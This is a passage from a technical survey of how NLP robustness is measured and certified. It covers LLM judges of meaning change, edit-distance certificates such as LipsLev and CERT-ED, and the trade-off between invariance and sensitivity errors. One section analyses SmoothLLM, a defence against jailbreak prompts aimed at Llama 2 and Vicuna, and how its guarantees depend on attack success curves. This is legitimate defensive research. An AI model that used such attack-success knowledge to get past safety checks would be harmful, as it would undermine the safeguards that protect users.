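Frias tried replacing the faulty cosine check with an entailment model. Its AUROC was 0.83 on the first set of rewrites but only 0.53 on the second (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.71). A model can do well on standard entailment tests without handling small edits. Frias notes that Hossain and colleagues (2020) found so little negation in those tests that a model could ignore it and still score well.

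### Asking a language model

One can ask a model judge a question that fits the purpose of the comparison. For the file prompts, the question could be whether an assistant should delete the same files in both cases. A competent judge would answer no for the prohibition, and it could check a list of the files before deciding about the rewording.

Language models used as judges are good at recognizing equivalent answers in different words. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which share no words and so would score 0 on word overlap. The paper's 4-billion-parameter judge differed in accuracy from a 235-billion-parameter one by only 1.4% on average. The smaller judge most often erred by rejecting less obvious rewordings.

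*Edit Recommendation* (2026) asked whether two requests to edit a text would produce the same edit. Its judge agreed with a human annotator on 93 of 100 pairs, against about 50 expected by chance. This is encouraging for comparing prompts, but the pairs came from a model's attempts to predict a user's next request, so they weren't chosen to differ by one word that changes the meaning.

Judges do worse on such minimal edits. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits were harmless, changing only formatting, tone or clause order, while others made the claim broader or more certain. The researchers converted each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off that kept the verdict the same for at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept the same verdict for 94.5%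 of harmless edits but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim.

The judges detected 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers but only 21.0% of removed hedges such as "may". The cosine check that Frias audited was similarly poor with "must" and "should", so two very different measures were both poor at detecting changes in the strength of a claim or requirement.

The judges in this test were mostly small, inexpensive models. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1% of the altered claims, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, detected 9.3%. Judging whether a claim goes further than its evidence supports may also be harder than judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), published some months before this test, already included edits that should reverse a judge's decision, although Chen and colleagues believed they were the first to measure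 this kind of sensitivity in judges.

Using two judges can filter out most failed edits, but it can also discard many successful ones. *Decodability Is Not Validity* tested a pair of judges on 529 edits to restaurant reviews, each meant to change the opinion of the food or the service. The judges' combined rule rejected 84% of the edits that had failed according to human readers, and 94% of the edits it accepted were correct. It also rejected half of the successful edits, partly for awkward wording or changes that the human labels didn't cover. When the judges saw previously accepted edits again in a different order, they rejected 6% to 14% of them.

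### What human ratings can settle

People can correctly judge many cases that a program gets wrong, but they need a precise question. On the usual similarity scale, as Cao describes it, 0.6 means that two texts are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. A rater could therefore give 0.6 to a request and a prohibition that reverses it. If asked whether the assistant should do the same thing in response to both prompts, the rater would clearly say no.

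Three annotators labelled all 478 edits for Chen and colleagues, and pairs of them agreed 85.2% of the time on average. Agreement was close to 90% for edits that changed the claim. It fell to 40.4% for edits that described something more precisely, because one annotator usually thought the extra description changed the claim and the others rarely did.

The annotators also found that some supposedly harmless edits changed the claim. A model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert that something is common knowledge. In the first batch of 46 edits, which included both this padding and more precise descriptions, most annotators saw a change in the claim in 67.4% of cases. After the researchers screened out such phrases, the figure fell to 10.9%. If they had relied only on models, they might have kept the faulty edits and wrongly counted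 the judge's reactions to them as errors.

### Comparing what a model would do

Output divergence compares the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs after each prompt. The next table measures this divergence with total variation distance and adds the rewording to the earlier invented example, in which a model either runs the delete command or doesn't.

| Prompt | Good model: probability of deleting | Distance from the original | Poor model: probability of deleting | Distance from the original |
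|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete the old files | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| do not delete the old files | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| remove files that are out of date | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The good model's distances match what the prompts mean. With the poor model, the opposite instruction is closer to the original prompt than the rewording is, a fault that a robustness test should expose.

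A model has too many possible answers to list, so researchers usually sample some or compare only the next token. If a model starts its reply to one prompt with "Deleting" and its reply to the other with "Removing", the next-token distance can be close to 1 even though both replies describe the same action.

Rizwan and colleagues used total variation to compare a model before and after one fact stored in it was changed. On prompts about other facts, the next-token distributions moved by 0.56 if the prompt was worded like the one used for the change and by 0.49 if it wasn't. Shared wording can therefore affect a model's outputs even when the question is different.

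### Reporting the edit count beside a meaning measure

Edit distance measures how much a prompt's wording changed, while a good measure of meaning shows whether the request changed. "Do not delete the old files" is two word edits away from "delete the old files" but makes a different request. "Remove files that are out of date" is seven edits away but makes nearly the same request. Neither measure can be worked out from the other, a point Chen and colleagues also make.

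The edit count also helps in judging the meaning measure itself. Suppose a study's measure correctly sorts 90% of pairs into same and different meanings. If the equivalent pairs are all one or two edits apart and the others share hardly any words, the measure may only be detecting word overlap. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with few, some and many edits would reveal this, much as Frias's comparison within columns did, provided each group contains both equivalent and different pairs.

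Combining cosine and word overlap into one score is riskier than reporting them separately. Frias trained a check on both, expecting it to correct for shared wording. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on the first set of rewrites but only 0.53 on the second. Word overlap for the faithful rewrites ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the second, so the correction that suited one writing session didn't suit the other. Separate figures would at least have let readers see that the wording had changed.

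## Guarantees that hold within an edit ball

A proof of robustness has to cover a precisely defined set of texts, such as every text within two edits of the original. "Every rewording that people would call equivalent" is too vague, so researchers who want proofs usually settle for an edit ball. The certified radius is the largest edit distance within which they can prove that a classifier's output stays the same. One way to find it is to limit how much a single edit can change the classifier's scores. Another is to run the classifier on many randomly shortened copies of the text and take a vote among the outputs.

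### Limiting how much one edit can change the scores

A text classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest. Suppose it labels a news item "sports" with a lead of 3.0 points over "business", the only other class, and one edit can change that lead by at most 1.2 points. After two edits, the lead is still at least 0.6. Three edits could reverse it, so the certified radius is 2:

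radius = ⌊margin / G⌋ = ⌊3.0 / 1.2⌋ = 2

The margin is the lead, G is the margin's Lipschitz constant (a limit on how much one edit can change the margin), and the brackets mean rounding down.

LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, computes G from the classifier's weights. The classifier turns each character into a vector. A convolution layer then slides a window along the text, multiplies each character's vector by a matrix that depends on the character's place in the window, adds the results and sets negative numbers to zero. Finally, the classifier sums these outputs over all windows and multiplies the sum by a separate list of weights for each class.

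Each step can enlarge a change by only so much, so G is a product of three factors:

- The embedding factor is the largest change that one character edit can make to the sequence of vectors.
- The convolution factor is the sum of the sizes of the window's matrices. A replaced character occupies every place in the window once as the window slides past, so each matrix acts on the change once.
- The output factor is the distance between the weights of the two classes.

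In the example, the embedding factor could be 2.0, the window could have three places with matrices of size 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the weights of "sports" and "business" could be 0.6 apart. Then G = 2.0 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) × 0.6 = 1.2. With more classes, the certified radius is the smallest value over all rival classes, so a class other than the runner-up can decide it. If "sports" leads "world news" by 3.5 points but their weights are 0.95 apart, G for that pair is 1.9. Since 3.5 / 1.9 rounds down to 1, the certified radius drops to 1.

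The convolution factor works for replaced characters, but it seems too small for some inserted or deleted ones. Deleting a character moves the rest of the text forward by one place, so every window that spans the gap covers a new combination of characters. For example, a window might have ten places with weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, applied to a long text that alternates between a letter with the value 1 and a letter with the value 0. The embedding factor is 1 and the convolution factor is 10, so one edit should change the summed output by at most 10, but deleting a single 0 from the middle lowers the sum by 15.

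Most of the models that Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested have windows of ten characters, so the problem could in principle affect them. The reported percentages may still be about right. When the researchers ran their classifiers on every text one edit away, they found more robust texts on all four datasets than LipsLev had certified. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that each certificate was correct.

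### What LipsLev certifies

Verified accuracy at a given edit distance is the share of test texts that a classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least that distance. On AG-News, the most accurate LipsLev classifiers labelled 74.80% of texts correctly. Their verified accuracy was 38.80% at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2.

The exhaustive check found that 62.07% of the items were robust at distance 1, so LipsLev missed more than a third of these robust items. But LipsLev took only about a hundredth of a second per item, while the exhaustive check took 29 seconds, because an AG-News item can have more than 85,000 neighbours one character away. At distance 2, the exhaustive check took too long to finish.

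The best verified accuracy at distance 2 was 1.83% on the film review sentences of SST-2, 6.80% on the longer reviews of IMDB, and 75.33% on Fake-News, although the Fake-News figure comes from only 50 articles.

Edits here are counted in characters, and the models are small classifiers with a single convolution layer. A radius of 2 covers the change from "now" to "not" but doesn't cover the change from "summer" to "winter", which takes four edits.

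A classifier also has to be trained for certification. With ordinary training on SST-2, the same kind of classifier reached 86% to 89% accuracy, but its constant G was between 129 and 2,850, and LipsLev could not certify any texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps the overall constant at or below 1. In the same comparison, this raised verified accuracy at distance 1 to between 7% and 11% but lowered ordinary accuracy to between 63% and 67%.

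Extending the method to transformers, the architecture of current language models, is harder. Transformers usually take tokens as input, so a proof would first have to bound how much one character edit can change the token sequence. Tao and colleagues measured only the average change, but a proof requires the worst case. Feeding characters directly into the model avoids the tokenizer, but transformers do poorly on character-level classification.

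A more basic difficulty is that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. The weights that mix information between positions depend on products of the inputs, so the same small change can have an ever larger effect as the inputs grow. Image researchers get around this by modifying the model or by computing a constant that holds only near one input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say neither solution is straightforward to adapt to edit distance.

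### Voting on texts with words deleted

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the model's weights. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes each word of a text independently with a fixed probability, often 90%, and has a classifier label what is left. It does this to thousands of copies of the text and returns the most common label. It extends RS-Del, a 2023 method that handled only two classes and which its developers had applied only to malware detection.

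Deleting words can protect against inserted and replaced ones. If two 200-word reviews differ in a single word, that word is deleted in 90% of the copies, and what remains of one review then has exactly the same distribution as what remains of the other. Only the other 10% of copies can affect the vote differently, so no class's share of the vote can differ by more than 0.1 between the two reviews.

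If *r* words differ and the deletion rate is *p*, all of them disappear from a copy with probability *p*ʳ. Each share of the vote can then change by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. Let μ₁ be the share of the leading class and μ₂ the share of the runner-up. The leader stays ahead as long as

μ₁ − (1 − pʳ) > μ₂ + (1 − pʳ)

Solving for *r* and rounding down gives the certified radius:

r = ⌊log_p ((2 + μ₂ − μ₁) / 2)⌋

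With a deletion rate of 0.9 and shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the fraction is (2 + 0.05 − 0.95) / 2 = 0.55. The logarithm of 0.55 to base 0.9 is 5.67, which rounds down to a radius of 5. After five replacements, the leader still has at least 0.54 of the vote and the runner-up has at most 0.46. After six, the limits are 0.48 and 0.52, so the result could change.

Insertions and deletions are never worse than replacements in this calculation, so the radius covers any mixture of the three. The radius can be much larger if the adversary can only add words, because the original text is then the received text with some words removed. In that case, the same shares certify 21 added words instead of 5 arbitrary edits.

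There are too many possible shortened copies to classify them all, so Huang and colleagues estimate the shares from samples. They use 1,000 copies to choose the class and 4,000 to compute the radius, and they replace the estimated shares with conservative bounds that hold with 95% confidence. Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike a correct Lipschitz bound.

### Accuracy and radii

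The formula limits how large the radius can be. The fraction can't fall below 0.5, even if every copy votes for the same class. With a deletion rate of 90%, the logarithm of 0.5 to base 0.9 is 6.58, so no text can have a radius above 6, however long or clear it is. The next table lists this limit alongside the results that Huang and colleagues report for a classifier built on RoBERTa, a transformer related to BERT, with distances in words.

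| Dataset | Average length | Deletion rate | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
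| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 | 13 |

The median radius equals the ceiling for spam and for LUN, so at least half of those texts could not have had a larger certificate at that deletion rate. The classifier still labels 97.81% of the messages in the spam dataset correctly when nine out of ten words are deleted. Spam presumably contains so many telltale words that the few left are enough to identify it.

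Film reviews fared worst, with accuracy falling by 5.2 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends more on single words such as "not". At a deletion rate of 90%, an added "not" remains in only one copy in ten. The method gets its guarantee by limiting the influence of every word, including those that should have a large influence.

It is also unsuitable for short prompts, because most of the votes would come from empty texts. With the same deletion rate, "delete the old files" loses all four words in 66% of the copies, and "do not delete the old files" loses all six in 53%.

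CERT-ED's radii are in words and LipsLev's are in characters, so comparing them requires a conversion. Changing one character inside a word is one word edit, and adding or removing a space is two, because it splits a word or joins two. A radius of 2 words therefore covers every one-character edit. The median radius on AG-News is 2, so CERT-ED protects at least half of the items against such edits, though it labels some of them wrongly. LipsLev verified 38.80% at one character. CERT-ED covers more items and uses a far more accurate classifier, but it requires thousands of model runs and its guarantee is probabilistic.

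### Adjusting the deletion rate to the length

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words before a classifier stops recognizing them. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, use this by raising the deletion rate with the length *n*:

rate = max(p_min, 1 − k/n)

*p*_min is the minimum deletion rate, and *k* is the average number of words to keep. If *p*_min is 90% and the average text has 230 words, *k* is 23, and a text of 1,000 words has a deletion rate of 97.7%. If that rate were fixed, the ceiling would be 29 edits instead of 6.

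Inserting or deleting a word changes the text's length, and therefore the rate, so the simple formula no longer applies. To certify a radius of *r*, the program goes through every way to divide *r* edits into insertions, deletions and replacements, and computes the worst possible vote for each. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group.

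The two versions raised the average certified radius by a mean of more than 50% across four datasets. Accuracy was at most about 2% lower than with a fixed rate. The gains came mainly from long texts.

The number of texts in the median edit ball rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to only four or five more word edits, because each additional edit in the *CERT-ED* results for long texts multiplied the size of the ball by several million. Most of the additional texts are gibberish. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance remains a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

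### Replacing thousands of model runs with one

Classifying 5,000 copies of every text takes too much compute for many uses. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a proxy that approves a text if the model gives the text's class a high enough score on a single randomly altered copy.

To choose the threshold, they run the slow certificate once on a calibration set, a sample of unlabelled texts like those the system will receive. The proxy can wrongly approve only texts that the certificate rejects, so they pick the lowest threshold at which it rarely approves such texts, with a margin because an adversary may have altered the text before it arrives. Approving a new text then takes one model run, and choosing its class still takes a vote over 50 copies, for 51 runs in all.

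The proxy's guarantee is weaker than a certificate because it holds on average over many texts rather than for one particular text. With the default tolerance of 5%, an adversary can get a changed output approved for at most 5% of future texts on average. The rate can be higher for a particular class or an unlucky calibration sample, and the guarantee no longer holds if the system starts to receive a different kind of text.

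The next table shows results on AG-News, based on a CERT-ED classifier. Certified accuracy is the share of items that were both correctly labelled and certified. The proxy covers only added words, while the full certificate covers all edits.

| Distance in words | Certified accuracy, full certificate | Certified accuracy, proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 23.5% |
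| 4 | 38.2% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 4.5% |

At distance 1, the proxy keeps more than three quarters of the full certificate's coverage. At distance 5, it approves only 4.5% of all items, less than the 5% tolerance. The guarantee would hold even if every approval were false, so it is useless at that distance.

One can also run the proxy first and then run the full certificate only on texts the proxy rejects. In an image experiment, this reduced the average number of model runs from 2,000 to 829 and approved no fewer images. Approvals from the proxy still have only the weaker guarantee.

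### What to certify when the output is free text

Voting works because a classifier has few possible outputs. A language model that writes freely could produce a thousand different replies to a thousand copies of a prompt, even if every reply gave the same advice. Certificates for language models therefore usually apply to something simpler than the reply, such as a class label, the final answer to a question, or a verdict on whether the reply is safe.

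*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies labels and answers from ChatGPT-3.5. A language model first picks the most important words in the text. The method then makes 1,000 variants by keeping a random selection of these words and replacing the rest with synonyms. It groups the variants by meaning, using embeddings, and keeps only the largest group for the vote.

Earlier work restricted changes to synonyms and used interval bound propagation, which computes the range of values that each number in a network can take. If any word can replace any other at every position, the ranges cover every text of the same length, and nothing can be certified. A short list of permitted synonyms keeps the ranges narrow and makes the certified texts closer in meaning to the original. The guarantee is only as good as the list, and it doesn't cover inserted or deleted words.

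Wang and colleagues also count only replaced words, and they count them in the shortened text. The average certified radius was 1.58 for SST-2, 3.51 for AG-News and 1.16 for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The guarantee does not cover edits that change which words the model treats as important.

These radii also depend on an assumption. If the shortened text has *n* words, each variant keeps *s* of them, and an adversary replaces *d*, then the probability that a variant keeps at least one replaced word is

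Δ = 1 − C(n−d, s) / C(n, s)

Wang and colleagues certify a text against *r* word replacements if the leading class is ahead by more than 2γΔ. Here γ is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how stable the answers are when synonyms replace words. For a text of *n* words whose variants each keep *s* words, Δ = 1 − C(*n* − *r*, *s*)/C(*n*, *s*), where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* words out of *n*. Suppose a text has 10 words, each variant keeps 3, and the vote is 0.9 to 0.1. The certified radius is 1 with γ = 1 and 3 with γ = 0.5. Underestimating γ therefore makes the certified radius too large.

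The proof also wrongly assumes that two texts produce identical variants whenever their kept words match. This would be true if the program filled the other positions without using the original words, but it fills them with synonyms of those words. If one text has "wonderful" where the other has "terrible", the variants will usually differ there too.

### A guarantee about a safety verdict

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, protects a language model against prompts designed to get harmful replies. It makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each copy, and collects the model's replies. A checker decides whether each reply is harmful, and the system returns one of the replies that match the majority verdict.

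The guarantee concerns the probability that the vote comes out safe, and the wording of the reply can vary freely. The other certificates show that a few edits leave the output unchanged, but this one relies on random edits to change the output by disabling the attacker's part of the prompt.

Robey and colleagues assumed that the attack always fails once at least *k* of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this with 500 harmful requests on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attack's success rate fell steeply as more characters changed but didn't reach zero. They therefore replaced "always fails" with "succeeds with probability at most ε", which is the same as the original assumption when ε is 0.

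Under the weaker assumption, the probability α that a single copy gets a safe verdict satisfies

α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr(at least k of the changed characters fall in the attacker's part)

In one of Kumarappan and Mehrotra's examples, the attacker wrote 100 of a prompt's 240 characters. The defence changes 24 characters, of which 10 on average are in the attacker's part. From their measurements on Llama 2, they estimate that changing 6 of the attacker's characters is enough to lower the attack's success rate below 5%, so *k* is 6 and ε is 0.05. The probability that at least 6 of the 24 changes fall in the attacker's part is about 0.98, which makes α at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies to reach a defence rate of 95%, although a majority vote over three would give about 98.6%.

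The result depends heavily on how the defence changes the prompt. When it altered consecutive characters instead of scattered ones, the fitted success rate was still about 9.7% after 10 changes. On that curve, the rate would fall below 5% only after 28 changes, more than the 24 the defence makes in this example.

Since ε comes from measured attacks, the guarantee holds only for attacks that behave like the measured ones. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say their curves may not apply to other models or attacks, and they assume an attacker can't adapt to the random changes.

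### What a certificate states

Edit-ball certificates all guarantee that the output is the same for every text in the ball. A classifier that ignored its input would satisfy this perfectly. Abad Rocamora and colleagues nearly trained such a classifier when they penalized the Lipschitz constant during training instead of fixing it. With the strongest penalty, one version labelled 56.2% of the SST-2 sentences correctly. Its verified accuracy was 55.7%, far above the 7% to 11% of their preferred method but the same as a classifier would get by always giving one label.

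Verified accuracy checks the label only for the original text at the centre of the ball. Suppose a system certifies its decision on "delete the old files" with a radius of one word. The certificate proves that the system makes the same decision for "never delete the old files", but not that this decision is right.

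## What this does to adversarial robustness evaluation

Most robustness tests count how often an edit changes a system's answer, so a system that makes the same decision for "delete the old files" and "never delete the old files" does well on them. But a changed answer is a mistake only if the correct answer stayed the same. Adding "never" reverses the request, so the decision should change too.

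### Two kinds of error

A sensitivity error occurs when the model changes its answer although the correct answer has not changed. An invariance error occurs when the model keeps its answer although the correct answer has changed. If the model answered the original correctly, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer stays the same | Right | Sensitivity error |
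| Correct answer changes | Invariance error | Right, provided the new answer is the correct one |

Morris and colleagues give an example of a sensitivity error, in which a BERT classifier correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative but switched to positive when "film" became "films". Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give an example of an invariance error. Their classifier had to decide whether "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" are the same question. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" in the first question makes them different questions, but the classifier still called them duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

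A classifier that ignores its input makes no sensitivity errors but makes an invariance error whenever an edit changes the true label of an input it had classified correctly, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They conclude that researchers have to track accuracy, sensitivity and invariance together, rather than a simple trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

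The same problem affects classifiers that are almost perfect on ordinary test data. Jacobsen and colleagues used an artificial task with two spheres around the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point lies on, but it ignores ten of the 500 coordinates when it measures the point's distance from the centre. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere until much of its distance lies in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier then places it on the inner sphere. This is a sensitivity error, because the point never left the outer sphere. The attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates. The classifier's measurement doesn't change, so it still places the point on the inner sphere, which is an invariance error. Each attack works on only one of the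 spheres, so a researcher who tried only one attack would find no errors on half of the points.

Some text classifiers also ignore part of their input by removing very common words first, and many standard lists of these words include "not". A classifier that removes "not" is completely robust to an inserted "not", for the same reason that it can't distinguish "good" from "not good".

### Why no radius rules out both errors

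Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, trace the two errors to a mismatch between distances and true labels. They call a distance aligned with the labels if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different one. In symbols, whenever *x* and *x*₁ have the same true label and *x*₂ has another,

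dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

Edit distance can place a prompt closer to its opposite than to a paraphrase. "Please get rid of the old files" means the same as "delete the old files" but is four word edits away from it, while "never delete the old files" means the opposite and is one edit away.

Let r* be the edit distance from a prompt to the nearest prompt with a different correct answer. Suppose a model answers the original prompt correctly, and a developer makes it give the same answer to every prompt within *r* edits of the original.

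If *r* is smaller than r*, every text in the ball has the same correct answer, so the model should give one answer throughout. But because edit distance is misaligned with meaning, some texts with that same correct answer lie outside the ball. The developer's guarantee doesn't cover those texts, so the model may make sensitivity errors on them.

If *r* is r* or more, the ball contains a text with a different correct answer. To count as robust, the model has to give that text the original's answer, which is an invariance error.

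For "delete the old files", r* is 1, so even a radius of one edit forces an invariance error. Covering the polite rewording would take a radius of four. Other texts, such as long reviews full of praise, have a larger r*.

A large certified radius forces an invariance error, whereas a small one allows sensitivity errors without forcing them. A model with a small radius could still handle every rewording outside it correctly, because it learned to do so in some other way. The argument therefore shows that enlarging the radius isn't enough on its own to avoid both kinds of error, but it doesn't prove that every model must make one or the other.

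Keeping the method would require a better distance, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the task itself. Given an aligned distance, one can store one correctly labelled example of each class and give every new text the label of the nearest example. That label is always correct, because the example with the same true label is closer than any other. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two texts to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

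Edit distance works poorly in a nearest-example classifier, which gives each text the label of the closest stored example. Suppose the stored examples are "a good film" and "a bad film". "Not a good film" is one word edit from the positive example and two from the negative one, so the classifier labels it positive.

The proof concerns perfect alignment on all possible inputs. A distance that only has to distinguish typing errors from other changes may be much easier to build than a sentiment classifier, and one that is wrong about a few texts in a thousand could still be useful. But the proof does mean that nobody should expect a simple count of edits to determine which texts should get the same answer.

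### A certified classifier that people disagree with

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Another group had trained a classifier and proved that, for 87% of the test images, its label is correct and stays the same if each pixel's brightness changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within this limit that would make people read the image as a different digit.

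The researchers made 100 images with a program that shifted, rotated and resized images of other digits to find the closest match to each original, then blended the original toward that match as far as the limit allowed. One of them also altered 50 images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled the results.

On the automatic images, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-made images, its label matched people's on 12%, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

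The proof was correct, and the classifier kept its labels almost everywhere, but for 88% of the hand-made images, at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit. The 12% figure doesn't estimate how the classifier does on the ball as a whole, because these images were designed to look like other digits. The limit was also generous. At 0.3, hand editing changed the digit people saw in only 26% of cases.

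A second version of the experiment is closer to edit distance because it counted how many pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changed. People saw a different digit in 55 of the 100 automatically generated images, and the successful images differed from the originals by a median of 25 pixels out of 784. When the digit had changed, an ordinary classifier agreed with people 80% of the time, while two of the classifiers most robust to changed pixels agreed with them only 38% and 47% of the time.

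Training against larger brightness changes also produced classifiers that agreed with people less often on the altered images. This happened even with limits below 0.1, where the label claim is far more plausible. A cautious radius may therefore not fully prevent the problem, because the excess invariance can extend past the radius used in training.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal any of this. Tramèr and colleagues explain that tidy datasets contain patterns that predict the label without defining it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and small changes to the image barely affect it. The number of praise words could be a similar clue in film reviews. A classifier that relied on it would label most reviews correctly but barely react to one added word, even if that word were "not".

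Randomly rotating and shifting the training images made such shortcuts less useful and brought the robust classifiers closer to people's judgment. However, those trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary classifier.

### A sentiment classifier that withstands one insertion

The argument applies to text almost unchanged. Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly labels "this film is good" as positive, and a certificate proves that inserting any one word leaves the label unchanged. "This film is not good" is one insertion away, so the classifier must incorrectly label it positive too. This error follows from the certificate's guarantee, whatever method produced the certificate.

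Suppose the classifier labels a share *v* of the reviews correctly with a certificate against one insertion, and some single insertion would reverse the true label of a share *q*. At least *v* + *q* − 1 of the reviews must then belong to both groups, and each of those guarantees an invariance error. If *v* is 80% and *q* is 50%, that is at least 30% of the reviews. Improving *v* to 95% raises the minimum to 45%.

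A classifier that always gave the correct label would change its answer for every reversing insertion, so its *v* could not exceed 1 − *q*, or 50% here. A leaderboard would rank a classifier with 100% verified accuracy first, even though that score would indicate that the classifier was faulty.

The value of *q* depends heavily on the data. One "not" reverses most five-word reviews but few reviews of 200 words.

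### Training against synonyms, testing with antonyms

Chen and colleagues looked for the trade-off in two language models, BERT and the related RoBERTa, which they trained on two tasks. The MNLI task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the Quora task is to determine whether two questions are duplicates. Their synonym attack on the trained models could replace any number of words with similar ones and succeeded if the model's answer changed. Their antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the answer stayed the same.

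They compared ordinary training with A2T, SAFER and their own method, balanced adversarial training. A2T finds adversarial examples during training and trains the model on them. SAFER randomly replaces words with similar ones throughout training, so that the model learns to give the same answer to all the variants. The table shows how often each attack on BERT succeeded, so lower is better.

| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | Quora, synonyms | Quora, antonyms |
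|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER cut sensitivity errors by more than two thirds on both tasks, but invariance errors rose by 5 to 6 points. The increase was larger for RoBERTa on MNLI, from 55.9% to 67.2%. SAFER would look like a clear improvement in a paper that reported only the synonym attack.

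The evidence for a general trade-off is weaker than the paper suggests. Chen and colleagues write that both A2T and SAFER leave models more vulnerable to antonyms, but A2T made the antonym attack on BERT succeed slightly less often on MNLI and clearly less often on Quora. RoBERTa got worse by only one or two points. When they added or removed negations instead of swapping antonyms, SAFER made the Quora model more vulnerable but had no significant effect on MNLI.

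SAFER's word lists may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues took each word's "synonyms" from its neighbours in a word-embedding space, where antonyms often lie close together. If some opposites got onto the lists, the training would have directly taught the model to ignore the substitution of a word with its opposite.

Balanced adversarial training gives the model one synonym version and one antonym version of each example. In its better variant, it adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

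max(0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant))

*d* is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, and *m* is a margin. The penalty is zero only when the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version by at least *m*. With *m* = 1 and distances of 0.1 for the synonym version and 0.3 for the antonym version, the penalty is 0.8, so training widens the gap between the two distances. This is Tramèr and colleagues' alignment condition with a margin, applied to the model's representations of three texts at a time rather than to all texts at once.

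The method reduced both errors compared with ordinary training, with almost no change in accuracy. The tradeoff was the loss of much of SAFER's protection against synonyms. On MNLI, for instance, the synonym attack succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 10.6% under SAFER.

The method's success against antonyms is also harder to interpret than it looks in the table. Chen and colleagues trained and tested the method with the same kinds of word swap, so a model could do well by learning to react to antonyms in general. An antonym also doesn't always change the correct answer. They mention the sentence "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", which still supports "we should have some outdoor activities" if "great" becomes "bad". A model that keeps its answer there is right, but the attack counts it as a failure.

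### How attack success rates go wrong

An attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack changes the model's answer while staying within its own constraints. Tramèr and colleagues follow common practice in their formal definition of a sensitivity-based adversarial example, which requires a small distance and a changed answer but only assumes that the true label stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues had earlier made the unchanged true label part of the definition. Without this requirement, an attack that adds "not" counts as a success when the model correctly changes its answer.

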